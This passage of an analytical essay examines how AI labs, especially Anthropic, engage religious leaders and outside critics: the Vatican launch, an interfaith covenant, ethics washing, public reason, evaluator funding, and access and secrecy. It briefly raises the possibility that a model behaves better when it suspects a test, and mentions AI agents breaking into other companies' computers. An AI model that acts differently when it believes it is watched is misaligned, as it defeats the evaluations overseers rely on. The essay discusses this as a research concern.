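Anthropic describes one experiment that came out of a meeting. Scholars who work on neuroscience and character formation kept returning to the role of other people in moral development. A mentor can serve as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to act against their values. Anthropic's researchers wondered whether a model might benefit from something similar, so they gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its own ethical commitments.

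Claude called the tool right before consequential actions and often noted its own conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision-making loop, rates of misaligned behaviour were "markedly lower" on several of Anthropic's internal tests. Anthropic did not give figures in its May account and said it was still working out how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from pausing.

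A simple comparison could help separate the effect of the pause from that of the ethical content. One group of runs would use the real tool, and another would use a tool that returned a neutral sentence of the same length. If both reduced bad behaviour equally, the pause would explain the reduction and the ethical content would add nothing. The researchers would also need to check whether a message about ethics makes Claude suspect a test. If it does, the tool might improve Claude's behaviour more in tests than in ordinary use.

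Even with these gaps, the experiment is the best available evidence that the meetings produced more than goodwill, because somebody's idea became a change that Anthropic could measure. The idea was also easy for a company to accept, since a better-behaved model is a better product and the tool didn't delay a release or give an outsider any power. The experiment shows that an adviser can influence a lab when their interests agree, but a critic needs to be able to influence a lab when their interests conflict.

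### Whether religion is a stock of moral rules

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, doubts that companies can get what they want from religion in this way. He told ABC News that people usually think of religion as "a rule book", which suits traditions built on scripture, mainly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Scholars have disputed this view for decades, because believers live their religion through ritual, relationships and local habits. A company that tries to extract moral principles from every faith may therefore favour the traditions that look most like rule books and distort the others.

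This objection applies readily to Sam Altman's 2025 statement that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Averaging makes sense for quantities, such as how much of their income people think they should give away, but much less sense for beliefs about what a person is.

In Cootsona's account of the March meeting, staff described an earlier discussion about what Claude should say to a user in despair. A Catholic had suggested telling the user that they are a child of God and that repentance offers a way back, even after failure. A Buddhist thinker had replied that the problem is attachment, and that we don't have a soul. Someone proposed training Claude to integrate both views, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that. A model could give bland advice that offends neither tradition, but that advice would leave out what each thinks is most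 helpful.

Keane's objection has less force against Anthropic's stated aim. The company says it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview, and it asked how good character forms, which is partly a question about practice. The reminder tool came from thinking about mentors and does not encode any tradition's commandments. Keane could fairly answer that a mentor is a person who knows you, and that a tool that returns the same few sentences performs a mentor's function without that relationship.

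Claude could draw on many users' own traditions, for example by giving a Catholic answer to someone who asks for help as a Catholic. This is less useful when a user never mentions religion, and someone still has to decide how Claude speaks to that user by default. Anthropic currently makes that decision, and consulting fifteen traditions may improve it but doesn't give any of them the power to make it.

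### The launch of the encyclical

The Vatican set the agenda for the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas* and invited Anthropic as a guest. The New York Times reported that Vatican officials chose Anthropic because it appeared to put ethics first, according to Hale. Cardinal Czerny first asked Dario Amodei, who declined, and Olah went in his place. A senior Vatican source told National Catholic Reporter (2026) that "we haven't usually invited someone from the outside".

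Each side stood to gain from the other's reputation. Camosy thought Olah's presence would give the encyclical "a kind of credibility" in Silicon Valley. Anthropic appeared beside the pope while it was seeking investors. Ricky Manalo, a priest who has taken part in Vatican meetings with AI developers, warned against reading the invitation as a blessing of the company. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit, called unease about the invitation a "valid concern". He feared the appearance might endorse the idea that superintelligent AI is acceptable as long as people can understand what it is thinking, even though "we still don't know how to control these systems".

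A few days before the event, Olah read an advance copy, including paragraph 99, which flatly denies that AI systems feel anything. Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious* quotes the Times as reporting that Olah was "so alarmed" that he proposed pulling Anthropic out. The Catholic Herald reports that he decided to attend because he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns. At the Vatican, he and his team privately lobbied the pope's advisers to take the possibility of AI consciousness seriously.

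Anthropic declined to give the Times details of these conversations, according to *Anthropic一直在积极游说梵蒂冈考虑人工智能意识* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The report also describes Olah as furious and says he threatened to withdraw, which is harsher than the wording Catholic Culture quotes.

Hale thinks the lobbying shows how little Silicon Valley understands the Church, and writes that no frontier lab "gets to edit its doctrine". That seems unfair to Olah. According to the quoted sentences, he asked advisers to take a possibility seriously. There is no mention in them of a request to change the text, which Leo had signed ten days before the launch. Outsiders lobby the Vatican all the time, and many governments keep ambassadors there to do so. Olah also had a real disagreement with paragraph 99.

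Anthropic's conflict of interest gives the objection more force, though not all of the company's interests favor saying that Claude might be conscious. A company whose product might be conscious sounds more impressive than one that sells clever software, and talk of a model's inner life could make it harder to hold the company responsible for what the model does. But if Claude can suffer, Anthropic would have to ask whether it is right to copy Claude, sell its work and shut it down, which would be very inconvenient.

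The disagreement is better evidence of independence than the friendly speeches were. Pope Leo kept paragraph 99, Olah described Claude's puzzling internal states to the same audience, and Leo thanked him for coming. Neither had to adopt the other's view to stay on good terms. However, the public learned about the proposed withdrawal and the lobbying four months later, from a newspaper, so people who watched the launch saw only the friendly part.

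### The Faith-AI Covenant

Anthropic and OpenAI met religious groups in New York in spring 2026 at the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva-based group that works on problems such as extremism and human trafficking, held the meeting and set its agenda. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* lists Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Mormon organisations among those present. The organisers planned further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi, and hoped eventually to produce norms that companies would follow.

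Joanna Shields, a leading partner in the project and a former executive at Google and Facebook, argued that "regulation can't keep up with this". In her view, religious leaders should speak directly to the people building AI because religious leaders have billions of followers and long experience of giving moral guidance. She also thought most of the people building AI want to do it right.

But slow regulation doesn't make voluntary norms effective. An agreement among Sikhs, Southern Baptists, Mormons and several AI companies, negotiated on three continents, may not be quick either. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part, said that religious communities "see priorities differently". Most builders' good intentions also don't answer the worry Olah raised at the Vatican, that incentives influence sincere people too.

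By the four questions, the Covenant does better than Anthropic's own meetings on the agenda, since neither lab organised it. Gerson could also speak critically in public about the project's difficulties. Its connections to the industry are less reassuring, because Shields also runs Precognition, which advises governments and companies on AI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*. This work gives her useful expertise, but also a reason to stay on good terms with possible clients. The plan as reported has no procedure for dealing with a lab that signs the norms and later breaks them, and without one the Covenant would depend on each company's goodwill.

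### The Rome Call's signatories

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020. Its six voluntary principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. It also called for new forms of regulation, especially for technologies such as facial recognition. Microsoft and IBM signed at the start, and Cisco joined later. National Catholic Reporter noted that Anthropic had not signed by the time of the encyclical.

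Facial recognition is a convenient test of the Rome Call's influence, because the document named it and both original corporate signatories soon changed their policies. In June 2020 IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress regulated it. Both decisions came in the weeks after a police officer killed George Floyd, during huge protests over policing and race, so the Rome Call may not have caused them. Amazon, which had not signed, suspended police use of its own system in the same week. In its letter to Congress, IBM appealed to its own principles. In 2023 IBM won a British government contract for a biometric system that included face matching, and said this was consistent with its earlier promise.

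Microsoft's later record is mixed too. In early 2023 it laid off a team that helped its engineers apply ethical principles to their products, but kept a separate office for responsible AI. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft opened a review and found evidence supporting parts of the report. In September, after months of employee protests, it cut off some services to the unit.

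The Vatican's principles covered privacy, but journalists and employees got Microsoft to act. Under the Rome Call, nobody was responsible for inspecting signatories or hearing complaints about them, so a company could neglect the agreement without formally breaking it. Its text may have helped employees argue for caution inside these companies. The public record contains no clear case of a signatory losing a product or a contract because of it.

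### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing means talking about ethics, or consulting others on it, to gain trust or avoid binding rules without changing conduct. Critics sometimes call it "pope washing" when the Vatican is involved. The charge against the labs is that consultation wins them trust, requires very little of them, and takes the place of rules that would bind them.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, sat on the expert group that wrote the European Union's AI ethics guidelines. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), he complained that industry dominated the group and that its members removed the "red lines" he had helped to draft, which included bans on autonomous weapons and on scoring citizens' behaviour. His case shows how a group consulted on ethics can weaken its own advice. The weaker guidelines didn't prevent binding rules, since the EU's AI Act later banned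 some forms of social scoring.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence and served as the US science envoy for AI, criticized the New York meeting. "At best it's a distraction," she told The Philadelphia Inquirer, and at worst it draws attention away from what really matters. She thinks Silicon Valley naively expected to find universal principles of ethics, discovered that there were none, and may now be turning to religion to deal with ambiguous cases. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objected that these discussions assume companies will build the systems, when people should be asking whether to build them at all.

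Green replies that Anthropic's effort is sincere. He told Scientific American that religious thinkers would quickly spot a fake, and that the company would struggle to recover from the backlash. He is probably right about the staff he met. But a guest sees only how people behave in the meeting, not what happens when a release date conflicts with the advice. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, suggests ignoring sincerity and looking at whether a company acts ethically and at the incentives in its business model. That is a better test, especially since people with a conflict of interest often don't notice their own bias.

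The first two parts of the charge are at least plausible on the evidence so far. Theologians have vouched for Anthropic in the press and in court, and a few days of staff time and some dinners are a trivial expense for a company of its size. Neither would be harmful, though, if the advice also changed the company's conduct, and the reminder tool is a small sign that it can.

The claim about binding rules doesn't fit Anthropic well. The company has funded a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation, and Amodei lobbied against a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. David Sacks, while advising President Trump on AI, accused the company of using fear to get regulation that would suit it. The claim fits the Faith-AI Covenant better, because Shields presented the covenant partly as a response to slow regulation.

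Chowdhury's worry about distraction also depends on who is distracted. A priest who spends two days at Anthropic would probably not otherwise have used that time to draft a bill on incident reporting. Legislators and voters are a bigger concern, since they may assume that moral experts are already watching a company when those experts have only been advising it on how its chatbot should behave.

Labs could answer much of this by publishing what their advisers recommended, which recommendations they rejected and why. American government agencies have to respond to significant public comments when they make rules. A lab that did the same would reveal few secrets, since most advice about character or honesty doesn't depend on how a model works. It would also have to let its advisers add items to the agenda, including Baker's question of whether to build the next model.

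## Objections to unelected critics

Someone could accept all five premises and still not want charities and churches to have a lasting role in judging frontier labs. Critics can be well informed and effective without having any right to their influence. They may also misunderstand the technology, serve their own donors or cause expensive delays. A lab that asks other people to restrain it may be avoiding its own responsibility to do so, even though it could restrain itself.

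### Authority and public reason

In a democracy, people who shape decisions that bind everyone should answer to everyone, but voters didn't elect the Future of Life Institute or the bishops, and they can't dismiss a charity's director or a pope. It also isn't clear that a pope speaks for the members of his own church. Jacobin's *The Human Soul of the Fight to Control AI* (2026) criticizes Leo XIV for preparing *Magnifica Humanitas* without continuing Pope Francis's practice of broad consultation.

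Critics can correctly answer that nobody elected the labs' executives either, but a second unelected group doesn't solve the problem. A better answer depends on what power the critics have and what reasons they give for using it.

The American political philosopher John Rawls developed an influential account of those reasons. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) starts from the fact that free people will always disagree about religion and morality. He argues that because laws bind everyone, people who make laws on fundamental questions should offer reasons that other citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably accept. He calls this public reason. Preventing deaths is a public reason for testing AI models, but a verse of scripture is not, because it has no authority for people who reject the scripture.

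Rawls applies this duty to judges, officials, legislators and candidates. He exempts the media, as well as churches and universities, which he places in the "background culture". Anyone may bring a religious doctrine into political debate, provided that in due course they give public reasons that are enough to support the same policy. Rawls calls this condition the proviso. *Religion in the Public Square* (2007) explains that the speaker needs independent reasons for the same conclusion but doesn't have to translate the doctrine. For example, Martin Luther King could quote the Hebrew prophets because he could also appeal to equal rights.

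Rawls treats broad secular moral theories in the same way as religions. A campaigner who wants a law because it would maximise the happiness of trillions of future people is in much the same position as a bishop who quotes Genesis. Some of the labs' secular critics therefore need the proviso, as the Church does, to bring their moral doctrines into public political debate.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues in *Religion in the Public Sphere* that citizens may argue in purely religious language, but only secular reasons should count inside parliaments, courts and ministries. Someone must therefore translate a religious argument into secular terms before it can affect a law, and Habermas thinks secular citizens should help. For example, they might turn the belief that God made people in his image into a claim about equal human dignity.

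Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Christian philosopher, thinks such limits burden believers unfairly. Many believers hold that they ought to base their decisions about justice on their faith, so asking them for separate secular reasons divides their lives in a way that secular citizens don't have to accept. He also said in *Rights and wrongs* (The Christian Century, 2008) that Americans don't share enough principles to settle their basic political disputes. Believers will still need other reasons to persuade people outside their faith, but he regards this as a practical matter, not a duty.

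Habermas accepts the complaint about unfairness for ordinary citizens but not for officials. Without a filter, he argues, a religious majority could use the state to impose its beliefs on people who had no way to assess the reasons. Defenders of restraint also say that laws with only a religious justification cause anger. Critics reply that silencing religious reasons may anger believers just as much, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religion and Political Theory*.

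### A bishop's criticism and a church's veto

Suppose a bishop says publicly that a lab released a model too early. All three philosophers would allow this. The bishop holds no public office and forces nobody to do anything, and the lab can ignore him.

After President Trump called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax", Pope Leo told journalists in September 2026 to take the experts' concerns seriously (Winfield, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*). An atheist can weigh that argument as easily as a Catholic can. Cummins (2026) similarly observes in *How I Learned to Fear AI* that Leo made the encyclical's case "with words and words alone".

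The position changes slightly when a pope speaks to legislators. *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026) describes how Leo warned Catholic politicians in August that algorithms were creating a new kind of domination. Leo may say this for any reason he likes. But a legislator who then votes for compulsory audits owes other citizens a better reason than the pope's approval. One is easy to find, since audits might prevent accidents.

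A law on what chatbots may say about abortion would be harder to justify by public reason. According to paragraph 56 of the encyclical, which The Libertarian Catholic quotes, reason can discover universal values by examining human nature. Rawls would not accept this as enough, because an argument can avoid scripture and still rest on a view of human nature that many reasonable citizens reject.

Suppose Congress sets up a board to license frontier models and gives a church a seat with a veto. The bishop who takes the seat becomes an official, so Rawls and Habermas would require him to give public reasons. But even excellent reasons would not justify the arrangement, because he could block a model that every other member had approved, voters could not remove him, and other faiths would have no equivalent power. Even Wolterstorff would have grounds to object, because he bases liberal democracy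 on the political equality of every adult and on officials who answer to the people.

American courts would probably also object to giving churches a veto over AI models. In *Larkin v. Grendel's Den* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that let churches block liquor licences for premises within 500 feet of them.

A lab could avoid the constitutional problem by giving a church a veto through a private arrangement, as Anthropic gave powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. But a mistaken veto would still hurt people waiting for a useful model, who would have no say in it. A seat that let the church read documents, question managers and publish a dissent, but not veto, would bring most of the benefit with much less of this risk.

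The authority objection is therefore a strong argument against giving unelected critics a veto, but it barely applies to criticism. Some critics are still heard far more than others. A pope can reach the world's newspapers from his plane, which a Catholic cleaner in Manila can't do. Rawls wanted public deliberation "set free from the curse of money", but rich charities also reach many more people than poor ones. Legislators who hold hearings on AI could partly correct for this by inviting people who have no press office.

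### Competence

The competence objection is that most outsiders can't judge a lab because they don't understand its models.

A critic with good values may still recommend the wrong remedy if he underestimates what AI will be able to do. For example, the Pope's encyclical offers retraining as a remedy for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* argues that retraining suits small-scale unemployment but would be inadequate for job losses on the scale that AI companies hope to achieve.

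But technical knowledge settles only some of the questions involved in judging a lab. Experts can determine whether a model can help a beginner make a dangerous virus, but their expertise can't settle whether the public should accept a 1% risk in return for faster medical research, or whether people who get none of the profits should have to bear that risk. The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks value questions like these get too little attention, and writes in *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* (2026) that almost no one is asking what purpose AI ought to serve.

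Technical findings and value judgements can't always be kept apart, however. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a claim depends on how bad a mistake would be. For an AI evaluator, let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, D the cost of delaying a safe model, and H the harm from releasing a dangerous one. Holding the model back is better on average when

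pH > (1 − p)D, which simplifies to p > D/(D + H).

If the harm would be 99 times as bad as the delay, the evaluator should hold the model back whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. If it would be only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Two evaluators who agree that the probability is 5% could therefore give opposite verdicts because they weigh the harm differently. An evaluator who calls that model "safe" has made a moral judgement, although the verdict looks like a measurement.

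Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing the 5% and letting others decide what to do about it. But they still have to choose which dangers to look for and when to stop looking, and a week spent on biological weapons can't also be spent checking whether a chatbot encourages suicide. Outsiders can't say how bad a harm would be until somebody explains what it would involve. The American bishops dealt with this in the 1980s by questioning defence officials for about two years before judging nuclear policy.

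Experts also disagree, so a bishop who defers to them has to choose which ones to trust. He can at least check whether their earlier predictions came true and whether they gain from being believed. The objection is right only in that outsiders who comment on a technical matter should show whose evidence they rely on. Leo's flat statement that AI systems feel nothing falls well short of that standard.

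### Critics' donors and causes

Critics also face incentive pressures. They need grants and want their careers to go well, and a group that exists to warn about AI would lose its purpose if AI turned out to be harmless.

The critics' motives became a political issue in September 2026. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a campaign to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Officials also attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out rationally how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many of the movement's followers work on AI safety at the top labs, and that opponents of regulation attack it to discredit wider worries about AI.

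In a social media post, Bass (2026) claims that the organisations that fund METR depend on Good Ventures, a foundation with most of its money in Anthropic shares, and that the same money pays for groups and journalists who warn about AI. He argues that the warnings get louder as Anthropic grows, and that the evaluators also get richer. Bass concludes that METR can't judge Anthropic independently and is in effect paid by it.

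Some of the background is accurate. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* reports that the couple moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle in 2025. Bass puts the stake's value at more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, which is plausible given how fast Anthropic's valuation rose. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the couple's fortune also supplied most of the $7 billion given away by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work.

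Bass's conclusion does not follow, because Anthropic can't cancel a foundation's grant. In Gujarat, auditors became much more truthful once the factories they inspected could no longer dismiss them. The foundation's Anthropic shares would also give an evaluator only a weak reason to be lenient. If a harsh report permanently cut Anthropic's value by 10%, the foundation would lose $770 million. If the foundation gave away 5% of its assets each year and the evaluator got 1% of that, the evaluator would lose $385,000 a year. That is a substantial sum, but few reports would lower Anthropic's value that much.

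The evaluator could lose its whole grant if the foundation disliked the report, so the foundation's attitude matters more than the shares it owns. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold, which is some evidence that METR doesn't feel it has to please the company.

Donations from Anthropic's own staff are a more serious concern. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that groups expecting some of this money still remember FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse in 2022 led to demands that charities return their grants. If a watchdog relies on yearly gifts from staff at the lab it watches, they can stop giving if they dislike its work. A single large gift with no conditions would be safer, because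 a charity that already has ten years' funding can criticize its donor and keep operating.

Another version of the charge is that warnings of danger help established labs by leading to rules that keep out new competitors. Whether this is true depends on the rule. The FRONTIER Act would put its heaviest duties on labs with more than $5 billion in revenue, so it would do little to protect them from start-ups. An antitrust exemption that let the leading labs agree on release dates would fit the charge much better.

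A critic's motives also don't settle whether a warning is true. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fears were sincere when he resigned from Anthropic, but describes the resignation as part of an organised campaign by a movement he had belonged to for years. Goertzel also repeats an account that Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares, in which case any publicity would have cost him a lot of money. Goertzel has a cause too, since he has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI, but readers can examine Coxon's reasons without trusting either man.

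### Whether critics correct one another

If every critic is biased, one might hope that their biases cancel out. This works only if they make different mistakes.

Suppose three critics each miss 30% of the dangers at a lab. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss only 2.7% of the dangers. But suppose they have similar training and friends, so that none of them would think of 20% of the dangers, and each independently misses an eighth of the rest. Each critic still misses 30% overall, but all three miss about 20%. A fourth critic like them would hardly change that share, while one who missed 60% of the dangers, but independently of the others, would cut it to about 12%.

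This is a good argument for listening to some critics who know less. Forlini cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which about 70% leaned left, 69% were male and 75% were white, with an average age of 32. A movement that uniform might easily overlook how AI affects an elderly widow or a Filipino call centre worker.

The encyclical and the reactions to it suggest that critics from different backgrounds notice different things. Leo saw that a perfectly obedient model would still give power to the few people who chose its values. Transformer saw that he had not taken the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Jacobin found that he identified injustices clearly but said little about the organised social forces that could confront them.

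Critics who want to be allies can also stop correcting one another. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Haggstrom thought the encyclical's treatment of paid work was superficial, but said he would readily forgive this to build an alliance against big tech. He still criticised what he considered a worse omission. A critic who depended on the Church's support might have kept quiet about both.

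### Delay and secrecy

A lab could welcome criticism in principle and still refuse outsiders access to its records and models. Outside testing takes time and confidential information can leak, and both the delay and the leaks help rivals that refuse such access. As a rough illustration, if a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, a month's delay would cost the company about $570 million at its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026. Patients and businesses that could have used the model during that month would also lose its benefits.

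These costs vary a great deal with the kind of access.

| Access | What could leak | Delay to a release |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of tests and incidents | Little, if the lab removes details that help attackers | None |
| Interviews with staff | Plans and internal disagreements | None |
| Records of past tests and incidents | Security weaknesses, research methods and customers' data | None, if the review comes afterwards |
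| Use of an unreleased model | How capable the model is and how to get round its safeguards | Days or weeks, less if testing starts during training |
| The model's weights (the numbers that make it work) | The model itself | Depends on the test |

Evaluators rarely need a copy of the weights, because they can usually test a model on the lab's own computers. They sometimes need unreleased models and detailed records, which labs have good reasons to be careful with. Religious leaders and most campaigners need neither, because an honest summary of the test results is enough to argue about how much risk is acceptable.

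Labs can also exaggerate how much a few more readers increase the risk of a leak. Anthropic promises to share its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees. If each of them had a 0.1% chance of leaking a report in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Adding ten equally trustworthy outsiders would raise it to about 19%. Outsiders might pose a greater risk than employees if they used less secure computers or later joined a competitor, but a lab can reduce both risks by keeping the documents on its premises and restricting where evaluators may work next.

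The worry about careless rivals applies mainly when only one lab has to grant access. A law requiring the same tests of every leading lab would mostly address it, but foreign labs might still escape the law, so the objection remains partly valid until other countries have similar rules.

### Asking others for restraint

When Olah asked outsiders to push labs in a better direction, a listener could fairly have wondered why Anthropic didn't go in that direction by itself. It chooses its own release dates, it signed its own data centre contracts, and three months before the speech it had dropped most of its firm promises to pause. A company that asks others to restrain it while it carries on as before doesn't deserve much credit for candour.

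The reply is that some restraint works only if others share it. Suppose each of two labs values the outcome at 10 if both test carefully and at 4 if both hurry. If only one is careful, it gets 1 and the other gets 12. Each lab does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, but both would sincerely vote for a rule that made them both careful. Rawls similarly describes reasonable citizens as willing to follow fair terms against their own interests "provided that other citizens also accept those terms".

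This reply applies to fewer harms than labs sometimes suggest. If a lab slows down alone, a less careful rival may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But if a lab stops its agents from breaking into other companies' computers, there are fewer break-ins, because its rival's agents don't break in more often as a result. A lab can also secure its test environments, report its incidents in full and let former employees speak freely without any competitor's agreement, so waiting for a law before doing these things is an excuse.

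Even when a lab does need others to act, its conduct can show whether its request is sincere. It should do the cheaper parts now, support specific rules that would cost it money, and not lobby against those rules in private. Anthropic does fairly well on this test. It has promised outside evaluators ongoing access without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei has asked for a law requiring such evaluators. It does less well on its promises to pause, which it weakened before the situation it feared had arisen. OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 only a year after it had lobbied against the bill.

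A request for outside limits also becomes less convincing if everyone knows the answer will be no. Forlini reports that Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown after Altman and Amodei warned loudly in September. The labs aren't to blame for his decision, but they can't use their request as an excuse forever. If governments keep refusing, a lab has to decide what it will do alone, and at what level of danger it would stop even if its rivals did not.

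Olah asked for critics, however, and critics don't solve a collective action problem the way a law can. Their pressure falls hardest on labs that care about their reputation, while a lab like xAI can stop answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. His request could therefore hurt Anthropic more than it hurts less careful competitors. That makes it look less self-serving than a request for a rule that binds every lab equally, but it is also less likely to slow the race.
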